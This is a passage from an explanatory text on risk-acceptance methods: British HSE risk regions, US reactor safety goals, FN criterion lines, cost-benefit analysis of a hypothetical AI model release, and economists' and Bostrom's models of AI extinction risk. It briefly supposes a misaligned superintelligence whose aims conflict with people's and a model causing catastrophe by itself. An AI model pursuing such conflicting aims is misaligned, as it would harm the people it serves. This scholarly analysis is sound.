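Ralph Keeney, who co-wrote the 1980 report, took up the first part in his book *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992). He thought people settled too quickly for familiar options, and advised them to start with their objectives. He suggested that they take one objective at a time, ask what they would do if nothing else mattered, and then look for options that serve several objectives together. If OpenAI cared only about preventing cyberattacks, it might withhold Astra from everyone. If it cared only about helping defenders, it might give all of them full access. Considering both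 objectives suggests giving the advanced capabilities to a few trusted defenders first, which is close to what OpenAI did.

The economist Martin Weitzman provided a stopping rule in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). In its simplest form, the rule is to investigate another option only if

*p* × *g* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that it turns out better than the best option found so far, *g* is how much better it would then be on average, and *c* is the cost of investigating it.

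Suppose the company with the poisonous gas has settled on the small tanks, at a total of $60 million including the charge for expected deaths. For $1 million it could study making the gas only as needed, with a one-in-five chance of finding a method that cuts the total to $45 million. The expected gain is a fifth of $15 million, or $3 million, so the study is worth doing. If it fails, the next idea might be an underground cavern, with a one-in-twenty chance of saving $10 million. The expected gain from studying that is only $500,000, so another $1 million study isn't worth doing.

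The cost of investigating includes the cost of waiting. Suppose the gas meanwhile sits in an old tank that causes one expected death a year. At $10 million per death, each month of delay costs about $830,000. If the first study took three months, its full cost would be about $3.5 million, and the company should skip it and build the small tanks.

Weitzman's analysis also implies that if two ideas have the same average value and cost the same to study, it is better to study the more uncertain one first. It has a greater chance of being excellent, and nobody has to adopt it if it turns out badly. This is a reason not to dismiss an option merely because little is known about it.

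The weak point is that *p* and *g* are guesses, often made by people with a stake in the result. A company that counts its own costs but not its neighbours' deaths will see too little value in further study and stop too soon. Neighbours who lose nothing from delay may want the study to continue too long. It would help to have someone without a stake make the estimates, and to publish a short reason for each serious option left out. For GPT-6 Astra, a paragraph on why OpenAI did not keep the model for internal use would have been a good start.

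## What fixed risk limits do, and the case for keeping them

A company may leave its best option off the list, and a regulator may have no way of knowing. A fixed limit still lets the regulator cap the risk anyone faces, which is much of its practical appeal. But real limits are seldom as simple as the invented rule of one expected death a year, which forced the regulator to choose option E over option F.

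### Britain's three regions of risk

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into three regions. The top region is unacceptable, and HSE rules out activities there whatever their benefits, unless someone can make them safer or there are exceptional reasons to keep them. The bottom region is broadly acceptable, and its risks are so small that HSE doesn't usually ask for more precautions. The middle region is tolerable. People put up with these risks for the sake of jobs, electricity or cheaper goods, on condition that whoever creates a risk keeps it as low as reasonably practicable.

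HSE gives approximate boundaries for the risk of death. The last column of the table comes from TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a Dutch teaching text, and shows how much life expectancy an average person would lose if exposed to that risk all the time.

| Yearly risk of death | Boundary in the British scheme | Life expectancy lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Upper limit for workers | 1,153 days |
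| 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit for the public | 117 days |
| 1 in a million | Top of the broadly acceptable region, for both | 1 day |

The lowest figure, one in a million a year, is based on a comparison with everyday life. It is a ten-thousandth of a person's yearly risk of death from all causes, which averages about one in 100 over a lifetime. The upper limits come from HSE's earlier work on nuclear power stations. HSE judged that a risk of one in 1,000 a year was about the most that any large group of workers could tolerate for much of their working lives, and made the limit for the public ten times stricter. HSE noted in the 1990s that other industries need not have exactly the same limits, because people may accept some hazards more readily than others.

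HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000 the yearly death rate was about one in 13,000 in farming and one in 21,000 in construction, far below the limit for workers. HSE also sometimes acts on risks below the lower boundary, in the broadly acceptable region. Gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year, but HSE still took action against landlords who skipped cheap safety checks and endangered their tenants. The scheme remains in force. HSE said in 2025 that it was moving the text to new web pages and did not intend to change the principles.

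### The choice inside the limits

Most decisions are made in the tolerable region, where employers have to compare precautions. Under the test from a 1949 court case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

Suppose 50 workers use a machine that gives each of them a one-in-5,000 chance of death a year, or 0.01 expected deaths a year in total. A guard that halves the risk and lasts twenty years would avert 0.1 deaths over its life. HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million in 2001, so the guard's benefit is worth about £100,000. If the guard costs £150,000, an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it, but the employer would probably still have to buy it, because the cost is only one and a half times the benefit. If it costs £5 million, the employer could refuse. HSE does not fix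 the ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and expects people to argue it case by case.

If each worker faced a one-in-500 risk instead, the upper limit would apply. The employer would have to reduce the risk or stop using the machine, even if the only available guard cost £5 million.

The British scheme is therefore a choice among options within a limit. Two factories can both comply and leave their workers with different risks, because a cheap guard is available to only one of them. The remaining risk depends on the options, as Fischhoff and colleagues said it should.

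The options also affect how strict the limits are. When a developer wants to build houses near a chemical plant, HSE generally advises against it if residents would face a risk of more than one in 100,000 a year, a limit ten times stricter than the general one for the public. HSE explains that refusing permission for new homes is cheap compared with making an existing site safer.

### The American reactor goals

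The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took up numerical goals after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when official inquiries told it to explain what it was trying to achieve. According to NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), the agency's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed a scheme in 1980 rather like the British one, with upper limits, lower goals and a cost test for further improvements. The test would have required spending up to $1 million to avert a later death from cancer and $5 million to avert an early death.

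The Commission's final policy of 1986 left out the cost test and kept two numerical objectives:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

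Later guidance converts these into yearly risks of one in two million (5 × 10⁻⁷) for prompt death and one in 500,000 (2 × 10⁻⁶) for cancer. These figures imply a yearly risk of about one in 2,000 from other accidents and one in 500 from other cancers. The Commission thought 0.1% was low enough that people living near a plant would have no special reason to worry. It added that a plant exceeding 0.1% would not necessarily add a significant risk.

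These are goals, not fixed limits in the strict sense. In 1990 the Commission said the estimates were too uncertain for the numbers to serve as licensing standards. A plant gets its licence by complying with the detailed regulations. The goals help the agency judge whether those regulations are strict enough and which improvements to existing plants deserve a closer look. The agency can order an improvement beyond what adequate protection requires only if it would make the plant substantially safer and the gain justifies the cost.

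Calculating deaths a mile from a reactor requires assumptions about where the radiation goes and how fast people leave. NRC staff therefore came to rely on simpler substitutes, such as a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. They also spent years trying to define a "large release" of radiation that should happen less than once in a million years of operation. They gave up in 1993 after finding that any definition would be far stricter than the two health objectives it was meant to replace.

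The goals cover only deaths. A reactor could meet both objectives and still have an unacceptable chance of an accident that forces people to abandon a city, provided that everyone got out in time. After the 2011 Fukushima accident made a large area uninhabitable, the staff asked the Commission whether to explore a similar policy for property damage outside the plant. The Commission chose to update its guidance on cost-benefit analysis instead.

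### Limits on accidents that kill many people

A dam that might drown a whole village can pose the same risk to each person as a road junction that kills people one at a time, so a limit on individual risk can allow both. Regulators who want to treat them differently often use an *FN curve*, which plots the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people against N. The FN curve is Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve with deaths as the measure of damage. The regulator draws a *criterion line* on the same graph, and a hazard is intolerable if its curve rises above the line at any point.

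HSE proposes one point for such a line by treating an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from a study of the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers judged the risk there to be just tolerable after improvements. HSE uses this political decision about one place as a guide for others, but warns that it might not suit very different hazards such as dams.

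Evans and Verlander (1997) argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that these lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions.

The conclusions can be unreasonable because only the worst point on the curve counts. Suppose the line allows accidents killing N or more people 1/N times a year, which is very lax but makes the arithmetic easy. Plant A has one possible accident, which kills 1,000 people and happens 1.1 times in 1,000 years. It fails because the line allows only one such accident in that time. Plant B's curve runs 1% below the line from one death to 1,000, so it passes. But B's expected loss is about 7.4 deaths a year, compared with 1.1 for A. Even someone who cares mainly about disasters has little reason to prefer B, which kills 1,000 people almost as often as A and has many smaller accidents too.

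*FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) uses two systems, both judged against the same 1/N line, to show the inconsistency. One system has an accident every ten years that kills 10 people, and the other has one every hundred years that kills 100, so each is exactly at the limit. If each is just tolerable alone, the two should be just tolerable together, so their combined limit should be 2/N.

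Accidents that kill at least 10 people now happen 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11 times a year, and the combined limit for 10 deaths is 0.2. Accidents that kill 100 happen 0.01 times a year, and the limit is 0.02. The ratios of frequency to limit are

0.11 ÷ 0.2 = 0.55 and 0.01 ÷ 0.02 = 0.5

The larger ratio determines whether the pair passes, so the pair seems to be at only 55% of the limit. This happens because the two systems reach the limit line at different points, and where one reaches it, the other has unused allowance. If both had accidents 50% more often, each would fail alone at 1.5 times the limit, but together they would pass at about 0.83 times the limit.

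If the limit for the pair stays at 1/N instead of doubling, the original pair fails at 1.1 times the limit, although each system passes alone. Whether or not the limit doubles, the verdict depends on whether the regulator counts one system or two. HSE's rule treats everything one company controls at one location as a single activity. This stops a company from dividing up its site on paper, but it doesn't justify treating two tanks as tolerable with two owners and intolerable with one.

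Evans and Verlander preferred to minimise *expected disutility*, an expected loss in which each number of deaths has its own weight, so that 100 deaths at once can count as worse than 100 separate deaths. Because expected disutilities add, two systems that are just tolerable always make a pair that is just tolerable. A fixed cap on total expected disutility, or on expected deaths, would also be consistent. Their result is therefore a strong reason to give up criterion lines, but not to give up all limits.

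### The case for limits, and the replies

#### People who would lose out

Suppose one worker cleans a chemical tank and has a one-in-100 chance each year of dying in it. Machines could do the job for an extra £200,000 a year. If preventing a death is valued at £1 million, removing the risk is worth £10,000 a year, so the machines would fail a cost-benefit test and the worker would keep cleaning the tank. Over thirty years, his chance of being killed would be about 26%. Under the British limit, the company has to buy the machines, find another method or stop.

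The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects to balancing one person's danger against other people's gains in this way. In his view, everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. Other considerations can override this right, but a saving for the company's customers isn't enough by itself.

Someone who prefers to compare options could count fairness among the objectives, or adopt Fischhoff's test that the benefits should outweigh the risks for every member of society. Neither fully protects the worker. If fairness has a finite weight, a large enough saving can outweigh it. A job that nobody should offer might still pass Fischhoff's test, because a man with no other income could gain from it on balance.

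Hansson's argument gives stronger support for having some protection than for any particular level of it. He holds that a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Nobody can check whether a risk meets this condition without looking at the benefits, and the condition gives no reason to set the limit at one in 1,000 rather than one in 2,000.

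#### Equal treatment

If regulators decide case by case, people who live near a plant that is expensive to clean up will face more danger than people near one that is cheap to clean up. A common limit gives them all the same minimum protection. HSE describes this as everyone having an unconditional right to a certain level of protection.

A fixed limit still leaves people unequally protected. In 1999–2000, farm workers were about 30 times as likely to die at work as service workers, though both groups were well within the limit. Regulators could instead treat people equally by using the same method and the same value per death everywhere, but this may not reassure someone who lives near the dirtier plant.

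Equal limits also require risk to be measured the same way everywhere. The Danish EPA's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* reports that different models can assign different levels of risk to the same type of plant. The Netherlands responded by standardising its methods, on the view that comparable results mattered more than correct ones. This is a reasonable way to treat companies alike, though it could leave all the risk estimates wrong in the same direction.

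#### Cheaper checking

A regulator can check a fixed limit with one risk estimate for one plant, but to check a comparison of options it needs the risks and costs of each option and must consider whether any options are missing.

That estimate can still be hard to get. If a hundred reactors each had a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of core damage, they would average 0.1 such accidents in total over ten years. The regulator would learn very little from a decade without one and would have to rely on a model, as it would when comparing options.

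Compliance is much easier to check when the limit applies to something an inspector can measure, such as the concentration of a chemical in workshop air. Britain had many limits of this kind in 2001, but they didn't correspond to any particular probability of death. HSE set the limits for some of the most dangerous substances at what was reasonably practicable in the job where exposure was hardest to control. An inspector could enforce such a limit without comparing options, because the committee that set it had already compared them.

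#### Commitment in advance

By the time a company has to decide whether to go ahead with a project, it has often spent most of the money and has customers waiting. Its managers may then find reasons to treat a delay as worse, or a death as less bad, than they would have a year earlier. People who set a risk limit in advance usually don't know which project it will stop, so they have less reason to adjust it to suit a particular project.

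A commitment can also bind people to a bad choice, as the limit did with options E and F. Whoever made the rule can often change it, as Congress did for the Tellico Dam. People who favour comparing options could instead commit to a procedure, by publishing the list of options and the value per death before anyone sees the results.

This would help, but a full comparison has many inputs, and someone under pressure can change the result by shifting only one or two of them. With a limit, managers can adjust only the risk estimate, and outsiders know which figure to examine. The protection is weakest when the true risk is close to the limit and a small change to the model is enough to pass.

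#### When every option is too dangerous

Even the best option on a list may be terrible, and a limit lets a regulator reject them all and demand a better one. HSE tells its staff to keep looking for other options if the existing precautions are not good enough, and to consider a ban if no option brings the risk down to a tolerable level. Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent cause of cancer, in 1967 because workers' exposure was so difficult to control.

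The obvious reply is that doing without the chemical was always an option. HSE's explanation for keeping the ban supports this, since it cites safer alternatives already in use and the disproportionate effort of controlling the risk. If every list of options included stopping the activity, a good comparison would recommend stopping when that was best. But companies draw up many of the lists and seldom include closing down. A limit is useful because it applies even when nobody has listed that option.

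A fixed limit is less useful when stopping the activity is impossible. Asbestos is already in many buildings, and somebody has to remove it before demolition. Firefighters may face risks above the limit while saving lives. HSE allows for such emergencies and looks for the best option overall, as it would have had to do without a limit.

### Who should set the limit

Norwegian regulations leave oil companies to define their own risk acceptance criteria for offshore work. In 2005, the Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven and his co-author Jan Erik Vinnem argued that companies would do better without predetermined criteria and should look for cost-effective ways to reduce risk. Aven and Eirik Abrahamsen argued in 2012 that if criteria are used, the authorities should set them, because a company doesn't bear all the losses from an accident.

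Suppose an offshore accident has a one-in-100 chance of happening and would cost the company $200 million and everyone else $300 million. A $3 million safety system would prevent it. The system would save the company an expected $2 million, which is less than its price, so the company has no financial reason to buy it. The expected saving for society as a whole, including the company, is $5 million, so society would be better off if the company bought it. A company that sets its own risk limit will tend to choose one it can meet without the system.

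The engineer Chauncey Starr was more optimistic about reactors. As NRC recounts, he argued in 1981 that the owner's wish to protect an expensive plant could be a stricter constraint than public safety. He still wanted the regulator to set requirements for features that protect only the public, such as the containment building and a remote site. This fits Aven and Abrahamsen's argument, since owners have the least reason to pay for those features. Designers of new reactors did later adopt a goal of one core-damage accident in 100,000 years, which was ten times stricter than the regulator's benchmark. The Commission praised the goal in 1990 but refused to make it a requirement.

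The question has come up again with new kinds of reactor. In 2019 Congress told the NRC to develop rules that would suit any reactor technology. In 2020 the NRC endorsed, with clarifications, a method the industry had written, under which a design's total risk "shall not exceed" the two figures derived from the 1986 goals. For designers who use this method, the goals have become much more like limits.

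Part 53, the rule the Commission proposed in October 2024, would leave those figures out of the regulation itself. Each applicant would propose its own measures of the plant's overall risk, with targets, for the Commission to approve. This would give companies some of the freedom that Aven and Abrahamsen criticised in Norway, but the Commission could still reject a target it thought too lax.

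## Cost-benefit and decision analysis

A fixed limit can rule out some options, but someone still has to choose among the rest. Formal analysis turns that choice into a calculation. Its two forms, cost-benefit analysis and decision analysis, share most of their steps but differ in how results are valued.

*Cost-benefit analysis* expresses every consequence in money. If an option has several possible outcomes, each with a probability *p*, a benefit *B* and a cost *C*, then

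expected net benefit = *p*₁(*B*₁ − *C*₁) + *p*₂(*B*₂ − *C*₂) + …

and the analyst recommends the option with the highest figure. *Decision analysis* uses utility instead of money. The analyst questions the people making the decision to find out how desirable each outcome *x* is to them, writes this as a number *u*(*x*), and calculates

expected utility = *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + …

Cost-benefit analysis and decision analysis can rank the same options differently. Decision analysis uses utilities, which can reflect that a second billion dollars may be worth less to a company than the first, or that a government may care about fairness, which has no market price. But these utilities come from the people the analyst questioned, whereas cost-benefit analysis is supposed to count what everyone affected would pay.

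### Three ways to release a model

Suppose a developer has trained a model that might help terrorists carry out a catastrophic attack. The developer can release the model in full, release it without its most dangerous capabilities, or delay the release for a year to build better safeguards. The benefits of these options are worth $10 billion, $6 billion and $4 billion respectively (all figures are invented).

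Analysts usually estimate the chance of a catastrophe by breaking the path to it into stages. For full release, they might put the chance that a capable group tries to use the model at 20%, the chance that it gets the help it wants at 25%, and the chance that the model is good enough for the attack to work at 10%. Multiplying the three gives a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. Restricting the model cuts the chance that the group gets the help it wants to 2.5%, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to 0.05%. Better safeguards after a delay cut the chance of getting help to 1%, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to 0.02%.

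The table shows the expected net benefit of each option for three valuations of the catastrophe, all in billions of dollars.

| Option | Benefit | Chance of catastrophe | Loss of 100 | Loss of 1,000 | Loss of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 10 | 0.5% | **9.5** | 5.0 | −40.0 |
| Restricted release | 6 | 0.05% | 5.95 | **5.5** | 1.0 |
| Delay | 4 | 0.02% | 3.98 | 3.8 | **2.0** |

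Full release is the best option if the loss is valued at 100, restricted release if it is valued at 1,000, and delay if it is valued at 10,000. As with the stored gas, changing only the valuation changes the accepted risk, here from 0.5% to 0.02%.

The last step is *sensitivity analysis*, which means changing the inputs to see whether the recommendation changes. Full release is best up to a loss of about $890 billion, restricted release from there to about $6,700 billion, and delay from there to $20,000 billion. Above that, the best option is cancelling the model, which brings no benefit and no risk. Advisers can use these switching points to see whether a disagreement affects the recommendation. If one puts the loss at $2,000 billion and another at $5,000 billion, they don't need to settle it, because restricted release is best either way.

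### Missing paths and very small probabilities

The same test is less reassuring for the probabilities. With a loss of $1,000 billion, full release would rank above restricted release if its chance of catastrophe were below 0.45% instead of 0.5%. Nobody could tell these two probabilities apart, and experts tend to be too sure of their estimates.

Leaving something out of an analysis can cause a larger error. In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, on Bikini Atoll. Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?* that its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, and that the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. The designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing, but it added a great deal of fuel. More careful arithmetic on the reactions they had included would not have revealed the mistake.

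How much an omitted path to catastrophe matters to a decision depends on which options it affects. The three-stage calculation covers only terrorists. If the model might also cause a catastrophe by itself, and this adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of every option, each option's net benefit falls by another $1 billion at a loss of $1,000 billion. Restricted release still comes first. But if the omitted path is instead an unforeseen way around the restrictions, which raises the risk of restricted release alone to 0.15%, the net benefit of restricted release falls to $4.5 billion. Full release then comes first, although its own risk has not changed.

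Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg also pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that when an analysis yields a very small probability, the chance that the analysis itself is wrong may matter more than the estimate. For the delayed release, the estimate is 0.02%. If there is a 1% chance that the analysts have badly misunderstood the model, and the true risk in that case is 5%, this possibility adds about 0.05 percentage points. That is more than twice the original estimate, so it would not be worth working out whether 0.02% should be 0.015%.

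### The value of a statistical life

The other big input is the size of the loss. American agencies express deaths in money using the *value of a statistical life*. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with figures updated in March 2026, sets it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The department has raised the figure from $9.1 million for 2012 as prices and real incomes have grown.

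Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to reduce their own chance of death by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call this total the value of a statistical life. It isn't the price at which anyone would agree to die. They infer such values mainly from the extra wages that people get for dangerous jobs.

At $14.2 million per life, a catastrophe that killed 70,000 people would be a loss of about $1,000 billion. At $1.4 million, the bottom of the range that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's contractor proposed, it would be about $100 billion. Someone who used the higher value and thought 70,000 deaths at once were ten times as bad as 70,000 separate deaths would put the loss at about $10,000 billion. All three columns of the table could describe the same event.

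Agencies sometimes change these values. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that valued children's lives at twice the adult figure. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026 and returned to one figure for all ages, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. The Commission's notice in the Federal Register (2026) quotes the economist Kip Viscusi, who objected that there was "no sound rationale" for the doubling. The same safety rule for cots could pass the cost-benefit test under one policy and fail it under the other.

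Wages reflect choices people have made about familiar dangers. For unfamiliar ones, Fischhoff and colleagues doubted that people already have values for an analyst to measure, and warned that the way the analyst asks can shape the answer. In a 1992 survey, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were about $80, $78 and $88. Taken literally, these answers imply that a bird in the largest group was worth about a ninetieth as much as a bird in the smallest. The respondents probably had no settled value per bird and named an amount that seemed reasonable for a good cause. If people answer questions about AI catastrophes in the same way, a survey can't establish whether the loss is $1,000 billion or $10,000 billion. People may need time and discussion to form a view.

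### Later losses and aversion to risk

Some losses come long after the benefits. Analysts usually reduce them by *discounting*, with the formula

present value = *X* ÷ (1 + *r*)ᵗ

where *X* is the later amount, *r* the yearly discount rate and *t* the number of years. If the $1,000 billion catastrophe would come 20 years after release, a 3% rate reduces it to about $554 billion. That is below the switching point of $890 billion, so full release becomes the best option. Any rate above about 0.6% would have the same effect.

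Discounting makes sense for money, because money invested today grows. It is harder to see why a death should count for less just because it happens later. The Department of Transportation raises the value it assigns to a life as incomes grow, which offsets part of the discount.

*Risk aversion* works in the opposite direction in this example. So far, a loss of $1,000 billion has been exactly ten times as bad as a loss of $100 billion. But people usually care more about an extra dollar when they are poor, which makes very large losses worse than in proportion. Economists often describe this with a utility function of the form

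*u*(*c*) = *c*¹⁻ᵞ ÷ (1 − *γ*)

where *c* is consumption, or what a person has to spend. The number *γ* measures risk aversion. When *γ* is 1, the formula doesn't work and economists use the logarithm of *c* instead. Consider a gamble that will either double your consumption or halve it. Someone with *γ* = 0 needs only a one-in-three chance of doubling to accept it. With *γ* = 1 the chance has to be at least one in two, and with *γ* = 2 at least two in three.

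### Testing before deciding

Formal analysis can also estimate the monetary value of further information. In the three-stage calculation, there was a 10% chance that the model was good enough for an attack to work. Suppose a perfect test could show before release whether it was, and a catastrophe would cost $1,000 billion.

If the model isn't good enough, which has a 90% chance, the developer can release it in full and get the whole $10 billion. If it is good enough, the chance of catastrophe is ten times the earlier estimate for every option, and delay is best, with an expected net benefit of $2 billion. The average over the two cases is

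0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2

Without the test, the developer's best option was restricted release, at $5.5 billion. The *value of information* is the difference, $3.7 billion, which is the most anyone should pay for the test.

Real tests are imperfect. A test that missed half of the dangerous models but never raised a false alarm would be worth only $1.6 billion. A test is worth nothing to a developer who will release the model in full whatever the result.

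### Weitzman's theorem

An expected loss can be infinite when there is no limit to how large the loss can be. Suppose a loss of $1 trillion has a one-in-1,000 chance, a loss of $10 trillion a one-in-10,000 chance, and so on, with each loss ten times as large and a tenth as likely as the one before. Each contributes $1 billion to the expected loss, so if the series never stops, the expected loss is infinite.

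Martin Weitzman proved what he called the *dismal theorem* in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He asked how much people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future. The amount is proportional to the average of *c*⁻ᵞ over the possible levels of future consumption *c*, because *c*⁻ᵞ is how much an extra unit matters to someone who has *c*.

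If future consumption is *c* = *e*ʸ, a very negative *y* means ruin. When *y* follows a normal distribution with a known spread, disastrous values are so improbable that the average of *c*⁻ᵞ is finite. But people have to estimate the spread from limited data. Allowing for this gives *y* a *fat-tailed* distribution, in which the probability of extreme values shrinks much more slowly. As consumption approaches zero, *c*⁻ᵞ then grows faster than the probability falls, so its average is infinite. This apparently implies that people should give up almost everything they have to protect themselves against the worst outcomes.

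Few economists took this as advice. William Nordhaus and Robert Pindyck replied that the theorem depends on letting the value of an extra unit of consumption rise without limit as consumption approaches zero, and that any limit removes the infinity. A limit seems reasonable even for human extinction, because most people wouldn't give up nearly everything to reduce the chance of it by one in a trillion. Weitzman agreed that an analyst could impose a limit, but pointed out that the recommendation might then depend heavily on where it was set. No one has data on where to set it, so for the most extreme risks, the calculation may mostly reflect an assumption about how bad the worst case is.

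### Jones on growth and extinction

Some economists have done cost-benefit calculations for AI. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagined an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. He asked how long a planner who cares equally about everyone should let it run.

Jones's rule compares the gain and loss from running the AI a little longer. He estimated that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. If the AI has a 1% chance each year of ending the world, the expected loss is 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so the planner should run it. At 2%, the expected loss is 12%, so the planner should never turn it on. Jones acknowledged that these risk figures were "completely made up".

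At a risk of 1% a year, the planner stops running the AI once people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption, because the loss then equals the gain. How soon this happens depends on *γ*. With *γ* = 1, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction is about one in three. With *γ* = 2, the value of extra consumption falls much faster, so the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction.

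In a second model, Jones replaced the yearly danger with a one-time risk when people first adopt the AI. The table shows the highest risk the planner would take. Without AI, growth would be 2% a year and 1% of people would die each year.

| Risk aversion (*γ*) | AI gives 10% growth | AI gives infinite consumption | AI gives 10% growth and halves mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
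| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite consumption adds surprisingly little in the lower rows because utility has an upper limit when *γ* is above 1, and 10% growth already brings people closer to that limit. When *γ* is 1 or less, utility has no limit, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. This is Weitzman's problem in reverse, with an unlimited gain instead of an unlimited loss. Jones found the result unappealing and preferred the higher values of *γ*.

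Longer lives make a much bigger difference. At *γ* = 2, halving mortality raises the cut-off from 4.9% to 29%, because additional years of life don't lose their value the way additional consumption does. If the planner cares more about the distant future, the cut-off falls when AI leaves mortality unchanged. But if AI also halves mortality, future generations benefit from living longer too, and in one of Jones's cases the cut-off rises above 90%.

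Jones assumed that a 10% chance of everyone dying is no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many would disagree, since humanity could recover from losing 10% of people but not from extinction, and Jones acknowledged that this could justify lower cut-offs. He also left out the option of delaying the AI until someone makes it safer. A planner who would take a 4.9% risk rather than go without AI forever might still refuse it if waiting two years would cut it to 1%. The cut-offs apply only to a choice between adopting the AI and never adopting it, so they aren't general levels of acceptable risk.

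### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In a second paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will be developed and considers how much to spend on making it safer. The paper starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

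The full model allows for the possibility that the money won't achieve much. Jones gives an approximate formula for the share of GDP to spend each year:

share ≈ (removable risk × value of life) − 1 ÷ (effectiveness × years)

In Jones's main case, the chance of extinction is 1% if nobody acts, and spending could remove at most half of that risk. The value of life is 120 times yearly consumption, so the first term is 0.5% × 120 = 0.6. Effectiveness is the fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove. Jones sets this at one half and spreads the spending over ten years, which makes the second term 0.2. The difference is 40% of GDP, far too large for the approximation to be accurate. The exact answer is 15.8% of GDP, or 8.3% if the chance of extinction is only 0.5%.

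These sums are enormous, even though the model places no value on future generations. But the estimate of how effective the spending would be is little better than a guess. If spending a year's GDP would remove only a tenth of the removable risk, the second term rises to 1 and the best amount to spend is nothing. Jones recognised that this happens for some combinations of low risk and ineffective spending, but in most of the cases he tried, it was worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year.

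In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a similar conclusion by a different method. Even with risk estimates at the bottom of the range among AI experts, the planner in their model would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the danger. They assume that this payment removes the risk entirely, so the figure measures the value of eliminating the risk and doesn't show that spending that much on research would eliminate it.

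Another doubt is whether a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one with aims that conflict with ours, would have an incentive to harm people. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that Jones's work assumes it would harm them. The answer would change the probability that goes into both of his models.

### Bostrom on when to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave much more weight to longer lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it with a chance *x* of killing everyone therefore raises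 life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If it extended life to only 60 years, the cut-off would be 33%.

Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them at once. He allows for this by counting later years of life for less, using *γ* = 0.26, a typical figure from health economics. This lowers the cut-off in the simple comparison only to about 93%, because 1,400 years is so much longer than 40.

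The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching, but most of Bostrom's paper also considers launching later. Each year of delay gives researchers time to reduce the danger, but about 2.5% of people die before they can benefit. If the risk is 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by roughly two percentage points. An early launch is therefore favored when safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, because the risk is soon low enough. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. Discounting tends to lengthen the best delay because the extra centuries of life count for less.

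He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In many of his cases, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before launching it. When he adds safety tests during the pause to the model, the best policy has no fixed launch date. The developer launches soon after good results and keeps working after bad ones.

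Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, read *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he called abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic in the paper's online discussion accepted the arithmetic but said it assumed away almost all the moral and practical problems. People also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, which life expectancy doesn't measure. Bostrom replied that he didn't endorse the paper's standpoint as the whole truth, but that it was worth working out one part of a complicated question at a time. He denied that the simple comparison made a 97% risk acceptable. In his preface to the online version, he advised readers not to dwell on the specific numbers.

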